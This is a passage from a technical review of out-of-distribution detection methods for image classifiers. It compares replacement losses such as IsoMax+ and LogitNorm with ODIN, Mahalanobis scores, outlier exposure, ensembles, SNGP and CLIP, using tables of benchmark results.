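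Ding and colleagues added altered ImageNet-200 images, such as corrupted photographs and drawings, to the ID test set. With the softmax loss, the near-OOD AUROC fell from 83.3% to 54.4%, which is close to guessing. It was 51.9% with LogitNorm and 52.3% with ELogitNorm. The new losses still did better on far-OOD images, with AUROCs of 72.4% and 73.6%, compared with 66.1% for the softmax loss. Most detectors in *OpenOOD v1.5* also lost more than ten points in a similar test on the full ImageNet, so the problem isn't specific to these losses.

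These figures may make the detectors look worse than they are in practice. The networks misclassified more than half of the altered images. The test counts rejecting any of these misclassified images as a mistake, but a user may prefer a rejection to a wrong label.

Hsu and colleagues' DomainNet experiment, which used photographs for training, separates the two kinds of change more clearly. At the usual threshold, the full Generalized ODIN method flagged 83.1% of quick drawings of the known classes, compared with 21.1% for the softmax baseline. It flagged only 14.0% of photographs of new classes, slightly fewer than the baseline's 15.3%. All of its gain on these two test sets came from flagging drawings of known classes. That is useful if any change in the input signals a fault, such as a broken camera.

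### Text and other data

Macêdo and colleagues describe IsoMax as "domain-agnostic", unlike detectors such as CSI that rely on altering images. The loss takes only a feature vector and a class label as input, so the same output layer can follow a network that processes sentences, medical records or sensor readings. DisMax is less general if it uses tiled images.

The fact that a loss can be used on text or heart recordings doesn't show that it improves detection there. Large gains on images often come from outliers that differ greatly from the training data, such as house numbers among photographs of animals. A customer-service classifier is more likely to receive an unfamiliar request that shares most of its words with a familiar one, and a heart monitor may record a new rhythm that differs only slightly from a known one. The image results are weakest on inputs this similar to the training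 data, called near-OOD inputs.

Image benchmarks can't establish whether the replacement losses work on other kinds of data. *OpenOOD v1.5* covers only image classification and lists language processing as future work. The galaxy study applies IsoMax+ in a new field, but its inputs are still images.

Someone with other kinds of data can test the replacement loss directly by leaving out a few known classes, training one network on the rest with the softmax loss and another with the replacement loss, and comparing how well each flags the missing classes. This requires no outside data, and it measures near-OOD detection because the missing classes come from the same source as the training data. Repeating the test with different missing classes would show whether any gain depends on which classes are left out.

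## Comparison with outlier training, post-hoc scores and ensembles

Some methods that accept one of the four drawbacks detect OOD inputs better than a replacement loss does. Training on real outliers improves detection the most, especially for near-OOD images, where replacement losses are weakest. ODIN and the Mahalanobis method slow inference and still perform worse than IsoMax+ in most direct comparisons. Some newer post-hoc scores are more competitive because they need no retraining and come close to LogitNorm on two of three benchmarks.

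### ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector

ODIN changes only how the score is computed from an ordinary softmax-trained network. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) divide the logits by a high temperature T, such as 1,000. They then apply the pixel perturbation that Generalized ODIN later borrowed, and use the top probability for the perturbed image as the score.

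The temperature matters because it changes how inputs rank. When T is large, the top probability is approximately

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{1}{K}\Bigl(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar z}{T}\Bigr),$$

where z̄ is the average logit, so ODIN ranks images by how far the largest logit exceeds the average. Suppose one image has logits of 10 and 9 for two classes and 0 for eight others, while a second image has 6 for one class and 0 for nine others. At T = 1, their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.98. At T = 1,000, they are 0.1008 and 0.1005, so the order reverses. Removing the entropic scale from IsoMax has a similar effect.

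The original ODIN experiments tested ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes, and chose the best pair for each OOD dataset using 1,000 of its images. The seamless conditions rule out this kind of tuning.

The Mahalanobis method describes the training features of each class by their mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. At a single layer, its score is

$$M(x) = \max_k \, -(f - \mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f - \mu_k) .$$

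The full method computes this at several layers, combines the results with a regression, and also perturbs the input. It leaves the classifier unchanged but needs the training images and further tuning.

Macêdo and Ludermir applied both detectors to softmax-trained networks. They tuned the detectors on adversarial examples instead of OOD images, which is closer to what someone deploying a network could do. The table gives the AUROC.

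| Network | Trained on | OOD images | ODIN | Mahalanobis | IsoMax+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 92.1% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 97.2% | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.5% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 88.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 85.6% | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.7% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
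| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.0% | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 92.6% | 98.3% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.0% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 71.0% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 83.1% | 87.3% | 90.5% |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 81.0% | 82.0% | 88.6% |

IsoMax+ beat ODIN in all twelve comparisons and the Mahalanobis method in ten. The two comparisons it lost were on resized TinyImageNet and LSUN, where resizing artefacts may have helped the Mahalanobis method.

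ODIN's original results show how much the tuning rule matters. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tuning on images from the test dataset, ODIN reached 99.2% on resized LSUN, about the same as IsoMax+. With CIFAR-100 it reached 91.5%, almost six points below IsoMax+. The main advantage of IsoMax+ on CIFAR-10 is therefore that it avoids tuning and slower inference, though on CIFAR-100 it is also better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

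The original IsoMax did less well. In the comparison by Macêdo and colleagues, the Mahalanobis method had a higher AUROC than IsoMax in 13 of 18 cases, usually by less than two points. But IsoMax+ doesn't improve on IsoMax everywhere. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, IsoMax scored 92.0% on TinyImageNet and 93.2% on LSUN, both higher than the IsoMax+ results in the table.

Beating these two detectors is now weaker evidence of a good method than it once was. In the OpenOOD results in *BootOOD*, ODIN's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 80.3%, compared with 87.7% for maximum probability. On ImageNet-200, a simpler Mahalanobis score reached 61.9% on near-OOD images and 74.7% on far-OOD images, compared with 83.3% and 90.1% for maximum probability.

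### When slower inference costs more than retraining

The DenseNet timings given earlier are typical. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Macêdo and colleagues measured 4.5 milliseconds for classification and scoring on a graphics processor, and 15.4 for the perturbation step alone. On an ordinary processor, the times were 22.3 and 250.4 milliseconds. They put the slowdown at about four times on a graphics processor and more than ten times on an ordinary one. IsoMax took 4.2 milliseconds on the graphics processor and 23.0 on the ordinary one, practically the same as the softmax loss.

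Retraining takes less computing time than perturbing every input if the model classifies enough of them. Training on 50,000 images for 300 epochs means processing 15 million images. If training on an image takes three times as long as classifying it, the run takes as long as 45 million classifications. The perturbation adds the equivalent of about 3.4 classifications per input, so by this rough estimate it takes more computing time than retraining after about 13 million inputs. A busy online service could process that many inputs in days, but a hospital scanner might never do so.

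By this calculation, a post-hoc score is the better choice if the network is already in use and handles few inputs. Retraining also involves work not counted in computing time, because the new network may make different mistakes and need testing again before it can replace the old one.

### Outlier exposure

Besides the labelled ID images x, outlier exposure trains on outlier images x′ and pushes their probabilities towards the uniform distribution U, which gives every class 1/K:

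$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x')\bigr) .$$

The weight α sets how much the outliers influence training. Inference is as fast as before, so the only extra work is collecting the outliers and training on them.

Macêdo and Ludermir compared outlier exposure with IsoMax+, which trained without outliers, by averaging TNR@TPR95 over SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, IsoMax+ flagged 94.6% of OOD images and outlier exposure flagged 94.4%, a tie given error margins of about 1.5 points. The results were also close with a ResNet-110, at 82.8% for IsoMax+ and 82.4% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, IsoMax+ was well ahead, with 80.6% against 36.4% for the DenseNet and 43.9% against 29.1% for the ResNet.

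The outlier training used only as many outliers as there were training images, and it might have done better with a larger and more varied collection. The test also contained no near-OOD images.

*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader comparison on OpenOOD with ResNet-18 networks. The table gives the AUROC from its experiments, except for the KNN (nearest-neighbour) row, which comes from *BootOOD*. Several CIFAR figures for older methods agree with those in *OpenOOD v1.5*, so they probably come from the same runs.

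| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, maximum probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Softmax, KNN | 90.7% | 93.1% | 80.0% | 82.8% | 81.6% | 93.2% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 82.2% | 93.3% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | 88.3% | 81.4% | 84.5% | 88.2% |
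| AOE | 95.6% | 97.0% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

Outlier exposure beats LogitNorm on near-OOD images on every dataset tested, by almost ten points on CIFAR-100. It has no clear advantage on far-OOD images, and on ImageNet-200 it scores five points below LogitNorm and two below maximum probability. Wan and colleagues' own far-OOD results on ImageNet-200 contradict their statement that methods using outliers generally outperform other training methods.

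The near-OOD gain depends partly on where the outliers come from, since OpenOOD's outliers for the CIFAR networks share a source with the TinyImageNet test images. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) report results separately for each test set, using a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure lowered the FPR95 from 43.3% to 2.5% on TinyImageNet, but only from 53.1% to 35.8% on CIFAR-100. It also helped on some very different images, lowering the FPR95 on SVHN from 25.8% to 1.1%, but the FPR95 on MNIST digits rose slightly.

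Outlier exposure trains the network to give every known class the same probability on an outlier. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, this applies even to a school bus, which looks much more like a truck than a cat. AOE, by Wan and colleagues, instead divides the network's own logits for the bus by a learned temperature and uses the resulting softer probabilities as the target. The network can then still give truck a higher probability than cat while becoming less confident overall. On CIFAR-100, AOE reduced the far-OOD FPR95 from 54.8% to 46.1%.

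Training with outliers can also lower accuracy. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, ordinary outlier exposure was 0.4 to 0.6 points less accurate than the softmax loss. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found a larger trade-off when they blended bird photographs with outliers from the web. With one mixing setting, adding a consistency penalty reduced the FPR95 from 3.5% to 0.4% but also reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 79.6%. For aircraft, the same penalty improved both measures.

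### Synthetic outliers

Before creating its artificial outliers, BootOOD trains a classifier to the point of neural collapse. It then mixes the features of two ID images from different classes:

$$h_{\mathrm{mix}} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda) h_j, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1 .$$

If the ten class means of a CIFAR-10 network have equal length and point in evenly spread directions, the midpoint between any two is 0.67 times as long. BootOOD therefore treats short features between classes as artificial near-OOD inputs. An extra output layer learns to sort these features into four target distances from the centre of the ID features, all shorter than the typical ID distance. Another penalty turns the features away from the known classes' weight vectors. BootOOD discards the extra layer after training, so inference is no slower.

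The published algorithm rescales each mixed feature to length 1 before computing the penalties. That would remove the difference in length that the geometric argument relies on, so the argument may not explain why the method works.

On near-OOD images, *BootOOD* reports AUROCs of 92.4% for CIFAR-10, 83.1% for CIFAR-100 and 84.2% for ImageNet-200. The CIFAR-10 result is about the same as LogitNorm's 92.3% in Wan and colleagues' table. BootOOD's own comparison gives LogitNorm only 65.6%, but that network classified just 59.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its training had clearly failed. On CIFAR-100, BootOOD improves more on LogitNorm, which reached 78.5%, but outlier exposure reached 88.3%, so the result doesn't support BootOOD's claim to beat methods trained with outliers. On far-OOD images from ImageNet-200, BootOOD scored 89.3%, four points below LogitNorm.

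These results also depend on using a different score for each dataset: feature length for CIFAR-10, entropy for CIFAR-100 and maximum probability for ImageNet-200. Feature length had an AUROC of only 43.1% on CIFAR-100, worse than guessing. According to the paper, the scores were chosen using only ID validation images. But those images can't show which score best separates ID from OOD inputs, so a user without outliers would have trouble making the same choice.

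### Ensembles, DUQ and SNGP

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to match on familiar images and differ more on unfamiliar ones, which lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction. Training and inference both take several times as much computation as with a single network.

DUQ and SNGP need only one network. DUQ compares the feature with a centre for each class, using a function that decreases with distance, and penalizes the network if its output changes too much or too little when the input changes slightly. SNGP restricts the weights of the hidden layers so that different inputs stay apart in feature space. Its output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Both methods try to prevent the network from mapping an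 unfamiliar image to a feature typical of the training data, which a new output layer alone can't prevent. According to Macêdo and colleagues, both require repeated training to tune their settings.

The next table compares wide ResNets. Speed is relative to an ordinary network, and the detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve. Macêdo and colleagues copied the figures for the ensemble, DUQ and SNGP from the SNGP paper and ran the other methods themselves.

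| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Speed | Other CIFAR dataset | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Softmax | 96.2% | 100% | 87.5% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 96.6% | 10.3% | 88.8% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DUQ | 94.7% | 45.0% | 85.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.9% | 62.5% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | IsoMax+ | 96.0% | 100% | 91.8% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | DisMax | 97.0% | 100% | 90.1% | 99.3% |
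| CIFAR-100 | Softmax | 79.9% | 100% | 75.4% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 80.2% | 12.3% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | DUQ | 78.5% | 79.9% | 73.2% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 79.9% | 74.9% | 80.1% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | IsoMax+ | 79.5% | 100% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | DisMax | 83.0% | 100% | 76.0% | 97.0% |

On CIFAR-10, IsoMax+ detects OOD images at least as well as SNGP and runs faster. On CIFAR-100, SNGP scores 80.1% at detecting CIFAR-10 images and DisMax scores 76.0%. This gap is larger than the combined error margins, and SNGP takes only about a third longer per image. SNGP preserves distances between inputs, which may help when classes are similar, but the networks come from different laboratories, so other differences could explain the gap. The ensemble also scores higher than DisMax on this test, but it takes eight times as long as a single network.

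### Are replacement losses and post-hoc scores complementary?

Macêdo and Ludermir call training methods and post-hoc methods "complementary rather than competitors". They suggest that the Mahalanobis or energy score could improve IsoMax+ further, but they don't test either combination.

Combining post-hoc methods with other losses gives mixed results. ODIN's perturbation improved Generalized ODIN on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10, and the DICE score performed worse with LogitNorm. The best evidence for combining them is that, on ImageNet-200, ELogitNorm with KNN missed fewer far-OOD images than either ELogitNorm with maximum probability or a softmax network with KNN.

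LogitGap, a post-hoc score that Liang, Hou and colleagues proposed in 2025, provides another partial test. It measures how far the largest logit exceeds the average of the others, usually counting only the highest 20% or so of the logits. If it counts all of them, it ranks inputs in the same order as maximum probability at a very high temperature, so it resembles ODIN without the perturbation. On a softmax-trained ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR95 from 37.2% to 34.9%. After outlier exposure, the average fell only from 14.9% to 14.5%. It fell more with MixOE, which blends ID images with outliers, from 39.5% to 31.2%.

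There is a reason to expect trouble with IsoMax+. Its logits are negative distances, so LogitGap over all K classes becomes

$$\frac{K}{K-1}\,\bigl(\bar D - D_{\min}\bigr) .$$

LogitGap is higher when the average distance to the prototypes is large. But Macêdo and colleagues found that ID images tend to have a smaller average distance than OOD images, and DisMax's composite score relies on this difference. LogitGap would wrongly treat a larger average distance as evidence that an image is ID. Anyone can apply a post-hoc score to a network trained with a new loss, but whether it helps depends on the combination of score and loss.

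A post-hoc score can also make the new loss unnecessary. In the OpenOOD table, KNN on an unchanged softmax network beats LogitNorm on CIFAR-100 for both near-OOD and far-OOD images, and comes within a point of it on ImageNet-200. LogitNorm is clearly better only on CIFAR-10. KNN requires the system to store features from the training images and search them for every input, but it is probably the first thing to try for someone who already has a working network.

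### Pretrained vision-language models

Some users no longer train a classifier. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images with captions, turns both images and text into vectors. To classify a photograph, it compares the image vector with the vectors for phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the phrase with the largest cosine. This resembles Scaled Cosine with text vectors in place of learned weight vectors. A replacement loss applies only if the user trains a new output layer or fine-tunes the model.

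"Out-of-distribution" also has a different meaning with CLIP. CLIP may have seen many foxes during training, so a fox counts as OOD only because the user didn't include "fox" in the list of classes.

Liang and colleagues tested CLIP with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and no further training. On the near-OOD set NINCO, its AUROC was 73.6% with maximum probability and 76.5% with LogitGap. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 80.0% on NINCO with the softmax loss and 83.2% with ELogitNorm. The networks and procedures differ, but training still seems useful with this many similar classes. CLIP did much better with fewer classes, reaching 91.1% on NINCO with LogitGap when given 100 ImageNet classes.

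Fine-tuning CLIP on a few labelled images can make detection worse. Without fine-tuning, its AUROC averaged 77.2% over three OOD datasets. CoOp, which adjusts the text vectors, lowered this to 74.8% with one image per ImageNet class and 76.2% with four. ID-Like, which also learns descriptions of artificial outliers, lowered it to 71.4% with one image per class and 67.5% with four. LogitGap raised the ID-Like figures to 78.5% and 74.5%.
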